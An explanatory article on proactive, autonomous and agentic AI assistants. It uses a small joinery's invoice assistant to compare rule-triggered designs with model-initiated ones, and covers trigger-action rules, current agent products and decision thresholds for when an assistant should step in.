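# Proactive and fully agentic AI: levels of autonomy and the place of rule-triggered assistance

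## What proactive, autonomous and agentic mean

Proactive AI assistants start helping without a user having just asked them to, whereas an ordinary assistant waits for a request, works on it and stops. A proactive assistant might chase an unpaid bill while its owner is busy, or have a new flight ready for approval by the time a traveller learns that the old one is cancelled. Some start when an event meets a condition that a person wrote in advance, which is called rule-triggered assistance. Others assess the situation and decide whether to step in without such a rule. Companies and researchers call both kinds proactive, autonomous and agentic, and the meanings of these words overlap enough that their differences take some work to explain.

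### Models, tools and the loop

Most current assistants of either kind contain a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text. By itself, the model takes in text and produces text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes. It can write a payment reminder, but it cannot send one or check whether the customer has already paid.

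A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as searching a mailbox or issuing a payment, that the model can request by name. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request. It also supplies memory, permissions and triggers. A trigger is whatever starts a piece of behaviour, such as a user's request, an outside event, a time, or the system's own review of the situation. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a model becomes an agent only inside a harness.

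The harness mostly runs the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's message and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model outputs a final message to the user.

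Macedo (2026) argues in *What makes a harness a harness* that a harness needs exactly four things: the loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters the model's limited working text, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying. Without the loop, the system would stop after one answer. The controls are needed to tell whether it did what it reported. None of the four concerns what starts the loop. In Bolin's description, a user's message starts it, but an incoming email or a scheduled time, such as nine o'clock, can take that message's place in the prompt, and the rest can run as before.

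### Four questions

Microsoft's *Add Event Triggers*, a lesson for people who build agents in its Copilot Studio product, shows how these words can be used interchangeably. The learner makes a help-desk agent. When someone adds a ticket to a list, a trigger passes the details to the agent, which emails an acknowledgement. According to the lesson, event triggers turn a reactive assistant into a "proactive, autonomous helper". In an archived release plan, Microsoft goes further and calls agents of this sort "fully autonomous".

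It is fair to call the agent autonomous in how it runs, since nobody is at the keyboard when the email goes out. But the word is a poor description of who made the decisions. The learner picked the event and the tool, specified what the email should tell the sender (we have your ticket and aim to respond within three working days), and instructed the agent not to wait for input, while the model writes the sentences.

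It helps to ask four things separately:

1. Who decides that something should be done now?
2. Who chooses the action?
3. Must a person approve it?
4. What can the system reach?

The word "initiative" refers to the answer to the first question, and it is easy to confuse with the trigger. A new email can start a model running and still leave the model to decide whether the email calls for any action. The email is then the trigger, but the model has the initiative. In the help-desk exercise, the learner had the initiative, some time before any ticket arrived.

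A person can choose an action in advance by writing a rule, or the model can choose it by picking tools as it runs. Many systems split the choice, with a person choosing the kind of action and the model filling in the content.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses the term intervention depth for how far a system goes before a person must agree. The system can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or execute without further confirmation. A person can also approve a whole class of future cases at once, through a standing permission that they can limit or withdraw. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) requires such permissions to be kept in a verifiable record, apart from the system's beliefs about what the user probably wants. A user's acceptance of earlier suggestions does not count as permission for the next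 one.

People seem most likely to forget the question of reach, or what an agent can access. Agents with event triggers in Copilot Studio run on the credentials of whoever built them, as Microsoft warns in the same lesson, so even a very simple rule can run with its builder's full access.

### One assistant, built five ways

Suppose a small joinery sends out a few dozen invoices a month and receives about as many from its suppliers. Some of each go unpaid. The owner could use any of the following assistants.

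- **Version A.** Fourteen days after an invoice falls due, a rule sends the customer a fixed reminder. No language model is involved.
- **Version B.** The same rule wakes a model, which drafts a letter to the customer. The owner reads the draft and approves it or doesn't.
- **Version C.** The same rule wakes an agent loop. The model might check the bank account for a late payment, read the correspondence, discover that the customer complained about a cracked table top, and choose between a reminder, an apology and a credit note. Nothing leaves the firm until the owner approves it.
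- **Version D.** No rule picks out the invoice or the moment. The model reviews the firm's invoices and messages and judges for itself when to speak, but all it can do is suggest.
- **Version E.** The model judges when to act and then acts. It pays a supplier before a late fee falls due, or agrees instalments with a customer, without asking the owner.

| Version | Who decides that now is the time? | Who chooses the action? | Must a person approve? | What can it reach? |
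|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rule's author, in advance | The rule's author | No | One email template |
| B | The rule's author, in advance | The author chooses a letter; the model chooses the words | Yes | The invoice record and a drafts folder |
| C | The rule's author, in advance | The model, from a set of tools | Yes, before anything is sent | Bank records, correspondence, drafts |
| D | The model | The model, among suggestions only | Yes, the owner takes up the suggestion or ignores it | Records to read, and a message to the owner |
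| E | The model | The model | No | Email, bank payments, terms with customers |

The five cannot be ranked on a single scale. The model takes the initiative only in D and E, while only A and E act on the outside world without approval. A manager who asked only whether a human signs off would group A, the fixed reminder, with E, the system that negotiates debts, although they have almost nothing else in common.

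### Autonomy and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, the two words most often treated as synonyms in this area. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. The paper mostly sets aside the question of whether a program really forms intentions, and in its examples agency depends on the tools a system has.

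They give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It cannot browse the web or change much, so its agency is low. But it may run continuously in the background of an application and work through large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so its autonomy is high. A second agent has many tools but stops to ask the user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. Versions A and C differ in roughly the same way. The reminder rule runs for years without the owner but can do only one thing, while the agent loop can do a good deal but has to check before any of it takes effect.

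Autonomy is therefore partly a choice. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. The owner of the joinery could turn E into something close to D, without changing the model, by removing the permission to pay and negotiate.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "autonomy" in a similarly thin sense, to mean automation without a human in the loop, and explicitly exclude independent volition. By this definition, rule-triggered systems can be highly autonomous. On six of the platforms they list, agents can start on an event such as a new email or a database change and run with no human involvement during the task. On HubSpot, a sales and marketing platform,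 actions require approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can work in the background without it. We can't tell from this whether the agent or the person who configured it decided that the email mattered.

"Agentic" is defined even more loosely. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum and, instead of adding another definition, lists the features that lead people to call a system more agentic: a complex environment, goals pursued without instructions on how, little supervision, the use of tools and planning, and a model that controls the sequence of steps. Policy writers sometimes use the term differently. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) generally reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective, which would exclude all five invoice assistants.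 A common stronger phrase, "fully agentic", describes a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out without approval, as Version E does. Sources differ on whether such a system must also choose when to start.

### The dispute over "proactive"

The older sense of "proactive" is fairly demanding. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties of a software agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. A reactive agent perceives changes around it and responds in good time. Pro-active agents "do not simply act in response to their environment"; they show goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative". In one example, a digital assistant receives an email saying that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and, without prompting, starts comparing travel options. The email triggered this, but the assistant seems to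 count as pro-active because it inferred a goal nobody had spelled out, getting its owner to the conference.

Three years later, in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) discussed the thermostat and xbiff, a small Unix program that shows an icon when new mail arrives. They accepted that both are autonomous but said that neither is an agent, because neither can act flexibly. Their definition of flexibility includes taking the initiative where appropriate. Version A is a similar kind of program.

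Two papers from September 2026 define proactivity in ways that disagree about such cases. Oh and colleagues define it as an agent's anticipatory behaviour, meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". They cite Wooldridge and Jennings as a source, but their design options expressly include work prompted by an outside event. A rule-triggered letter counts on the natural reading of this definition, since no one asked for it that morning. One might object that, in the case of the fixed reminder, whoever wrote the rule did all the anticipating.

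Tang and colleagues make that objection into a definition. A system's action is a proactive intervention, on their account, only if it meets four conditions:

1. The system itself introduces something that the current request or preset rule did not already entail. This may be an opportunity to help, a time to start, a subgoal, a step to gather information, or a commitment to act on the outside world.
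2. The system had a real alternative, such as staying silent, simply completing the specified task, or doing something else feasible.
3. It selected the action from beliefs about the user's objective, the environment and the consequences.
4. The objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a shared task.

A system is not being proactive when it only chooses the wording or search path for content that someone has already requested. A timer that the user set initiates the interaction, but the system has still made no proactive decision, because the user's rule fully determines when the timer goes off.

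Most of the disagreement is about whether a rule written in advance counts as a request. Tang and colleagues treat it as one. In their formal model, a present request and a preset rule both supply the "task specification", and proactivity is whatever the system adds to that. Oh and colleagues count assistance as proactive if there is no explicit request, and they treat the event as only one of several things that may prompt the agent to look for useful work.

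More sources support the narrow reading. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that rules keyed to events are useful and often necessary, but argues that they do not amount to "situated judgment", because a rule identifies a category of event while the importance of the event changes from day to day. An invoice two weeks overdue matters little if the customer always pays in the third week. The paper also counts a decision not to act as a possible result of proactivity, which a fixed reminder can never produce. In robotics, *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) classes systems that respond to external events as reactive, though it concedes that the field lacks a clear definition of proactivity for artificial agents. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) summarises workplace research, in which proactive behaviour is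 self-initiated, looks to the future and departs from the prescribed role without explicit directives. By that definition, a clerk who sends reminders on day fourteen because the manual requires it is doing the job properly but is not being proactive.

The dispute is about usage, so no experiment can settle it. Kaur and colleagues find the word applied to at least three kinds of design: systems that predict a need, systems that keep pursuing a goal over many steps, and systems that negotiate with the user over who acts next. The broad sense matches how products are sold and is probably too common to dislodge. It does little harm if writers also say who had the initiative, which matters when something goes wrong. If version A pesters a customer who has already paid, the owner can find the faulty condition and rewrite it, but there may be no such line to correct if version D raises the wrong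 invoice at the wrong moment.

In the joinery example, the narrow definition clearly excludes A. Under most versions of the instructions it also excludes B, where the model only chooses the wording of a letter that the rule requires. D qualifies, even if a timer starts the model's review every hour. Tang and colleagues accept a similar case from health care, in which apps decide at preset times whether to prompt a patient, provided that the decision depends on the context.

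Version C is harder to classify. If the rule instructs the model to find out why an invoice is unpaid and propose a response, reading the correspondence is just a way of following the owner's instruction. But suppose the model also notices that the firm charged the same customer twice in the spring, and proposes a refund, which no rule required. If the model could have left this out and judged that the owner would want to know, the proposal meets all four conditions, even though a rule started the run. The definition applies to single actions, not whole products, so a rule-triggered assistant can take both proactive and non-proactive actions in the same run.

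## How rule-triggered assistance works

Versions A, B and C of the invoice assistant all wait for the same rule to trigger, and most of what the owner can predict about them comes from that rule. Engineers call it an event-condition-action rule. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, give the general form as IF a trigger happens, WHILE conditions are true, THEN apply an action.

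### The rule, step by step

The event comes first and is a change at a particular moment, such as a customer's email arriving, somebody marking an invoice as paid, or the clock reaching a scheduled time. The software then tests the condition, which describes how things stand at that moment, for example that an invoice is unpaid. If the condition is false, the software does nothing more until the next event.

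Several rules may match at once. Suppose the joinery has one rule that sends a reminder on day fourteen and another that sends regular trade customers a monthly statement instead. Both match a builder's overdue invoice, and if the software runs both, the builder gets two letters. To prevent this, the owner can rank the rules in advance, or the software can apply the rule with the more specific condition, here the one about trade customers.

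Only then does the action run. In version A, the software copies the customer's name and the amount into a template and emails it. The whole assistant fits in a few lines:

```
EVENT      the clock reaches 09:00
FOR EACH   customer invoice
CONDITION  today is exactly 14 days after the due date
           AND the status is "unpaid"
ACTION     email the standard reminder to the customer
```

On the morning of 16 March, three invoices that fell due on 2 March come up.

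| Invoice | Status in the records | What has happened | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookcase | Unpaid | The customer forgot | Sends the reminder |
| Door | Paid on 9 March | The customer paid | Nothing |
| Table | Unpaid | The customer emailed a photograph of a cracked top, and the owner agreed to replace it before payment | Sends the reminder |

The rule ran as written on all three, and the third customer is now annoyed. The invoice record has no field for the owner's promise, so the condition can't account for it. The owner could add a "disputed" status and have the rule check for it, but somebody would have to remember to set it.

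The rule has a second gap, which doesn't show up with these invoices. If the office computer is off on 16 March, the bookcase customer never gets a reminder, because on 17 March the invoice is fifteen days late. To fix this, the rule should change "exactly 14 days" to "at least 14 days" and also check that no reminder has gone out yet. Without that check, the customer would get a reminder every morning until the money arrived.

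### From production systems to IFTTT

Artificial intelligence researchers were dealing with problems of this kind in the 1970s. Their production systems kept a store of facts and a set of rules, each of which paired a condition with an action. The program found every rule whose condition matched the facts, picked one, ran it, and started again with the changed facts. OPS5, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon University, would not run the same rule twice on the same facts, a restriction that would have prevented the daily reminders to the bookcase customer. Among the remaining rules, it gave priority to those that matched recent facts, and then to those with more specific conditions.

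In a production system, a rule could run whenever the facts matched its condition, with no separate event to trigger it. Database researchers added the event in the 1980s, notably in the HiPAC project. They wanted active databases, which would respond to changes in their own data as well as answer queries. Specifying an event for each rule meant the database did not have to test every condition after every change.

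Trigger-action services brought a simpler version to people who don't program. The best known is IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", which connects household devices and online services with rules such as "if it starts raining, turn the lights blue". According to *SAFECHAIN* (2019), IFTTT's users had created more than 19 million rules by 2015, and the service was running rules 600 million times a month.

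The simplest IFTTT rule has one trigger, one action and no condition. This covers most of what people want, but not all. *InstructableCrowd* (2019) cites a 2014 finding by Ur and colleagues that 22% of the behaviours people came up with need more than one sensor or device. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) appears to report the same data in more detail. Of 1,590 smart-home programs, 77.9% fitted a single trigger and a single action, while 16.9% needed several triggers. In practice, "several triggers" usually has to mean one event and some conditions, because two events rarely happen at the same instant.

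These services also dropped most of the mechanisms for choosing between rules, so each rule runs independently. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) attributes the trouble that even experienced programmers have with sets of rules to this independence, and quotes a hobbyist who needed "literally YEARS of these types of mistakes" to get a home working properly. It proposes grouping related rules around a shared state. An invoice at the joinery would always be in one state, such as sent, overdue, reminded, disputed or paid, and each rule would move it from one state to another. A second reminder could not go out by accident, because the first would have moved the invoice out of "overdue".

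### Four places for a language model

A language model can help write the rule, test its condition, compose the content of its action, or take over after the rule fires. The owner can predict less with each successive role, though this needs qualification for the first.

*FARM* (Badalov and Yoon, 2026) describes a system that turns an ordinary English request into an IFTTT rule. The system has to choose among 1,724 triggers and 1,287 actions, or about 2.2 million pairs. It then has to connect the two by using pieces of data from the trigger, which IFTTT calls ingredients, to fill the action's fields. For example, the title of a new article could become the title of a note.

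Two small text-matching models first shortlist five triggers and five actions. The system ranks the 25 possible pairs, mostly by whether the trigger supplies the data that the action needs. A language model then splits the request into an event and an action, picks the trigger, picks the action and fills in its fields, and grades the result, with a separate prompt for each of these four steps. If the grade is low, the system goes back and tries another choice.

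FARM chose both the right trigger and the right action for 81% of clear requests, 70% of requests that involved rarely used functions, and 62% of vague ones, such as "track my fitness stuff". Taking the top match from each shortlist would have been right for only 58% of the clear requests. Badalov and Yoon ran the pipeline with a small open model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Small. A stronger model could not have added much, because the shortlists included both the right trigger and the right action for only 85% of clear requests.

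On an easier test, which requires only the right services (such as Google Sheets) and not the right functions within them, FARM scored 79% and the best of the earlier systems in the comparison scored 58%. FARM scored slightly lower on this test than on the harder one, and the reason is unclear.

The figures are also little evidence of whether the finished rules work. Badalov and Yoon leave running the rules on the live service to future work. By their own measure, fewer than half of the claims in a generated rule could be verified against the descriptions of the functions involved. FARM cannot yet handle a request with two parts, such as turning off the lights and locking the door.

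In one of FARM's worked examples, the user asks, "Change light to green if stock price rises." FARM picks a trigger for a percentage rise during the day over one for a price threshold, and enters the living-room light, though the user mentioned neither a percentage nor a room. The rule passes the final check with a score of 0.85 out of 1. Once the user saves it, the rule behaves the same way every time, with no further involvement from the model. But the model has made some of the choices about when to act and on what, and in the saved rule they look the same as the user's own.

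**Testing a vague condition.** The condition missing in the table customer's case is easy to state in English: don't send the reminder if the customer has complained. A model could read the recent emails each morning and answer yes or no. The check would still happen at a fixed time and have two possible outcomes, but the answer would be less certain, because the model might miss a politely worded complaint or treat the same email differently after an update.

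In version B, the rule sets the timing, recipient and type of letter, and the model writes the text. That text could include a discount the owner never offered, which is a good reason for version B to wait for approval.

**Running an agent loop.** In version C, the rule sets when the run starts, and the owner chooses the tools. The model determines the rest during the run, including which records to read, how many steps to take and whether to propose anything. The owner can still be certain that nothing will happen on day thirteen, and that the assistant can't issue a payment if it has no tool for payments.

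A developer can combine ordinary code and a model in the same task. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide for users of its Hermes agent, describes a website monitor in which a script fetches the page and works out what has changed before each agent run. The model then only has to reason about the change. This division seems sensible because code can compare two pages reliably.

### Triggers in current products

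Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product behind the help-desk exercise described earlier, mostly uses the fourth arrangement. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes the sequence. A trigger registers an event, such as a new file or a completed task, and sends the agent a message called a payload. The payload contains details of the event and can also include instructions. The agent reads the payload together with its general instructions and chooses one or more actions.

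The agent "doesn't create a new action or topic on the spot", so it can choose only from those its author has defined. Microsoft warns that a conflict between the payload and the general instructions can still cause errors or unexpected results. It also advises authors to have the agent call fewer than 15 actions in a row because longer sequences become unreliable, a precaution that a fixed program would not need.

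Once published, an agent reacts automatically each time a trigger's event occurs. Before that, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, the agent's author tests a new trigger by causing the event once, picking the resulting payload from a list and sending it to the agent by hand. Administrators can block event triggers altogether.

Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a similar feature in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A routine is a saved prompt with a set of code repositories and connections to other services. It runs on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when an event occurs on the code-hosting site GitHub, and it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed.

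OpenClaw is a personal agent that people reach through chat apps such as Telegram. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five ways to start a job: at a set time, at a regular interval, on a calendar-style schedule, when a particular command finishes, or when a long-running program produces new output. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that the scheduler runs outside the model and saves jobs to a file so that they survive a restart. A job set for nine o'clock therefore starts at nine without any decision by the model.

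### A timer that wakes a model to look for work

OpenClaw also has a feature that is much harder to classify. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a timer that wakes the model every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day unless the user restricts it to certain hours. The model checks for anything that needs attention and messages the user if it finds something. Otherwise, it returns a fixed code, which the software discards without notifying the user.

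A timer set by a person is as fixed as any other trigger in this section, but it determines only when the model looks. Whether the model then has the initiative depends on how much its instructions leave open. Suppose the joinery's owner has a model wake every half-hour. If it is told to list invoices that are fourteen days overdue, it does the same job as version A but costs more. If it is told to look for customers who seem unhappy, it is following a rule with a vague condition. If it is told to see whether anything needs attention, it has to judge what matters and when to speak, which makes it version D.

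Even under the narrow definition of proactivity, whatever the model raises under the last instruction is its own addition. The instruction could be read as a standing request that the model's findings answer, but "anything that needs attention" doesn't specify what to raise.

OpenClaw's documentation covers much of this range. The sample checklist in *cron vs heartbeat*, from when the project was called Clawdbot, included scanning the inbox for urgent emails and reviewing "any pending tasks". OpenClaw's *Automation* likewise recommends the heartbeat for checking the inbox and calendar. But the heartbeat's default prompt, which OpenClaw calls "intentionally narrow", tells the model to follow the user's checklist and not to infer old tasks from earlier chats. Users are told to create a separate scheduled job for each recurring check they want, and they must opt into proactive heartbeat behaviour.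 The stated reason is that a new installation should stay quiet instead of going back over stale conversations. The heartbeat runs every 30 minutes either way, but the narrow prompt leaves far more of the initiative to whoever writes the checklist.

OpenClaw can also infer follow-ups from conversation, such as asking how an interview went, if the user turns this feature on. In that case, the system sets its own trigger instead of checking at a time that a person chose.

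### Collisions, loops and misread rules

Rules that work well separately can fail when combined. Two rules with the same trigger may lock a door and then unlock it, while the household believes it is locked. Rules can also trigger each other. Suppose the joinery's reminder reaches a customer on holiday, whose email program sends an automatic reply, and another of the joinery's rules acknowledges every incoming email. The two programs will keep replying to each other until something stops them. OpenClaw has a partial defence for its heartbeat, which slows a loop without ending it. Turns started by an event must be at least 30 seconds apart, and a further guard applies after five starts within a minute.

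It isn't clear how common such problems are in real homes and offices. Badalov and Yoon cite Wang and colleagues, who found potential conflicts, endless loops or similar weaknesses in 66% of the IFTTT set-ups they examined. Those set-ups were synthetic, so the figure is better evidence of how easily rules interact than of how often people encounter such problems.

The evidence about the people who write the rules is better. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) identified ten classes of bug and tested 153 participants on a series of rules, half of which contained a bug. Most classes of bug made it harder for participants to predict what the rule would do. This is worrying because someone who wrongly predicts what a faulty rule will do has little reason to correct it.

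Zhang and colleagues studied whether people could repair faulty rules. They gave 30 participants a simulated house and five sets of rules that were nearly right, such as one that kept a room bright but sometimes opened the blinds while people slept. Of the ten participants who worked without help, at most two found a completely correct repair on each of four tasks. Five did on the easiest task, which involved changing a single time value.

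The most damaging mistake was misreading the parts of a rule. It occurred in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, and all 21 failed. Several participants thought that "IF brightness goes below level 3" applies for as long as the room is dark, but it applies only at the moment the reading drops. The same confusion between an event and a state makes the joinery's "14 days" so awkward. Others thought WHILE meant the same as IF. One participant believed that "IF clock turns 11pm, WHILE the gate is closed, THEN arm the central alarm" would also close the gate. Participants also expected rules to cancel each other out. For example, they added a rule to close the blind at ten, hoping it would stop an existing rule from opening it later.

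Programming experience could even hinder participants. Seven gave up on one task because they were determined to write a loop, which trigger-action rules do not allow, and six of them had at least some programming experience.

Tools that suggest repairs help people fix faulty rules. In another group, participants pointed to things that had happened wrongly or failed to happen, and software generated possible repairs. This group did significantly better than the unaided one on three of the five tasks. A third group, for whom the software inferred the faults from their behaviour, did significantly better than the unaided group on only one. When participants misread the rules, they still reached a correct repair in 14 of 23 sessions in the first assisted group and 12 of 20 in the second. But in 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, participants rejected every correct repair they were offered. One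 did so because she thought an extra condition would make the rule run more often.

The groups were small and the house was simulated, so the exact rates may not carry over. The result still matters for systems like FARM, where the natural safeguard is for users to read a rule before saving it, because many would probably approve a wrong rule or reject a right one. A plain preview of what the rule would have done last month seems more useful than the rule's text. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) takes a similar approach, with a tool that warns of possible problems across a user's whole set of rules and simulates the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 people, the tool helped participants find problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

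### When people stop listening

A correct rule can also fail if all it does is show a message, because people can ignore it. The longest record of this is in medicine, where prescribing software typically shows a warning when, for instance, a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. In their research review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

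A high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians were careless. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) counted 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%, and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy warnings and kidney-function warnings at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney-function overrides. Most of the allergy warnings were therefore unnecessary, while clinicians ignored most of the kidney-function warnings even though these were usually right.

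The override rate alone does not distinguish these two sets of rules. The joinery's owner could have the same problem when counting unsent drafts in version B, because a high count might mean that the rule fires too often or that the owner has stopped reading the drafts out of fatigue. This fatigue also affects people who approve an agent's actions.

### Triggers that outlive their authority

A rule keeps working until somebody turns it off, which is most of its appeal. It can therefore go on acting for someone who no longer wants it to, or who no longer has the right to ask. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general problem of agents that keep information between sessions. This information includes triggers, permissions, credentials and open commitments, any of which can authorise a later action. A stored credential, for example, may grant access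 long after the user meant it to lapse. People rarely re-examine the authority behind such records. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving this information than to governing it or giving it up.

If the joinery's bookkeeper sets up the reminder rule on her own account and then leaves the company, the rule may be forgotten but keep running. In version A, the worst result is probably an email sent in a former employee's name. In version C, the rule starts a model that can read bank records. This risk is pressing in Copilot Studio because it relies on the builder's credentials.

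An agent can also still run automatically after a user switches off a trigger. Setting OpenClaw's heartbeat interval to zero stops the recurring schedule, but some events, such as the end of a background command, can still wake the agent.

An expiry date is easy to add as one more line in the condition, and it would eventually stop a forgotten rule. But if the bookkeeper who authorised a rule left halfway through the year, the rule could keep running until it expired. To prevent this, the software has to check each time the event occurs whether the person who authorised the rule still has the authority to do so. If the run takes long enough for that to change, the software has to check again before acting.

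## How a model decides when to step in without a fixed rule

In versions D and E of the invoice assistant, the model has to decide for itself when to step in, without directly observing what the owner wants. In most research on this problem, the system estimates how likely it is that the user wants help, and steps in if the expected gain outweighs the expected nuisance.

### The threshold for stepping in

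*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the calculation behind LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

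There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either steps in or stays silent. Each outcome has a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help:

```
value of stepping in = p × u(step in, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(step in, unwanted)
value of silence     = p × u(silent, wanted)  + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)
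```

Only the differences between these utilities matter. Let b be how much better off the user is with help than with silence when they want it, and c how much worse off when they don't. Stepping in is better when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

```
p > c / (b + c)
```

Horvitz calls the probability at which the two options are equally good p*. It is one half if b and c are equal, and it falls as help becomes more valuable or interruptions become less disruptive.

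Suppose the joinery's payment to its timber merchant is due tomorrow, with a fee if it is late. The model has to guess whether the owner wants to pay today. The owner may be holding the money back because half the oak never arrived, which no record shows. Let silence be worth 0, and a suggestion +4 if the owner wants to pay today and −1 otherwise. Then b is 4, c is 1, and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20.

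If the probability that the owner wants a suggestion is 0.30, seven out of ten suggestions will be unwanted, but making them still gains 0.5 points on average. An assistant can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth having, if its mistakes do little enough harm.

### Why acting takes more certainty than suggesting

Version E can also pay the merchant without asking. Suppose this is worth +6 if the owner wanted it, since there is no message to read, and −14 if not, since the owner must then recover money from a supplier who is in the wrong. If the only alternative is silence, paying is worthwhile when the probability that the owner wants it is above 14/20, or 0.70. But the assistant could also make a suggestion, which changes this threshold.

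| Probability that the owner wants to pay | Stay silent | Suggest | Pay without asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.5 | −12 | Stay silent |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 | −4 | Suggest |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 1 | Suggest |
| 0.95 | 0 | 3.75 | 5 | Pay |

Compared with a suggestion, paying gains 2 more points when the owner wants it and loses 13 more when the owner doesn't, so the same formula gives a threshold of 13/15, or about 0.87. The assistant should therefore stay silent when the probability that the owner wants the payment is below 0.20, suggest it between 0.20 and about 0.87, and pay above 0.87. A developer who compared paying only with doing nothing would set the threshold at 0.70, and the assistant would pay between 0.70 and 0.87, where it should have made a suggestion.

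An assistant usually needs more certainty to intervene more deeply. A suggestion already brings most of the benefit, and the owner can refuse a wrong one, which limits the damage. Acting saves the owner a little more effort but removes that protection. The difference in certainty needed to suggest and to act is smaller when mistakes are easy to undo. For example, if a wrong payment lost 4 points instead of 14, the assistant should pay when its certainty is above 0.60.

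The penalty for interrupting also depends on the moment. If the owner is at the table saw and an interruption carries a penalty of 3 points, the threshold for a suggestion rises from 0.20 to 0.43. Horvitz recommends that a system consider holding a message until it will distract the user less. He also recommends doing less when unsure. For example, if LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week.

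The formula is reliable only if its probability is calibrated, meaning that the owner wants to pay in nine out of ten of the cases the model rates at 0.9. If the owner wants to pay in only six out of ten of those cases, the assistant will still pay and lose 2 points on average, when a suggestion would have gained 2. The point values, such as −14 for a wrong payment, are also human judgements, so a person still sets part of the policy even in version E.

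### Separating need from acceptance

Recent work with language models starts from *Proactive Agent*, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024. They collected and simulated records of people coding, writing and going about daily life, and trained models to propose a task or stay silent as events came in. They scored the results on a test set called ProactiveBench, using a judge model trained on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals.

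Their better model reached an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines precision, the share of suggestions that were right, with recall, the share of opportunities the model caught. The model had 100% recall, but its precision was just under 50%, meaning about half of its suggestions were unwelcome. Much of the later work tries to reduce these unwelcome suggestions.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, replace Horvitz's single probability with two: the probability that the user needs help, and the probability that the user would accept it if offered. Their system speaks only if:

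```
p(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN)
```

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed opportunity. When need is certain, this is Horvitz's threshold with C_FN in place of the benefit. The threshold rises as need becomes less likely. With the invoice figures of C_FA = 1 and C_FN = 4, the system needs an acceptance probability of 0.20 if need is certain, 0.33 if the probability of need is 0.50, and 0.71 if it is 0.10. This would stop an assistant from repeatedly proposing pleasant things nobody needs, such as a nicer letterhead.

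Relying on acceptance is risky because people also reject help they need. Clinicians overrode most of the kidney-function warnings that Nanji and colleagues studied, although the warnings were usually right. A gate that relies on acceptance could learn to withhold such warnings unless someone set a very high penalty for missing a needed one.

PRISM also limits how much the model reasons. The model first estimates both probabilities in a fast pass. It makes a single slower pass only if the acceptance estimate is close to the threshold, where more reasoning is most likely to change the decision.

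Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,800 examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On ProactiveBench it reached 77% precision, 99% recall and an F1 of 86.61%. Three language models, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, judged these results by majority vote, but human experts' judgments gave a similar F1 of 84.85%.

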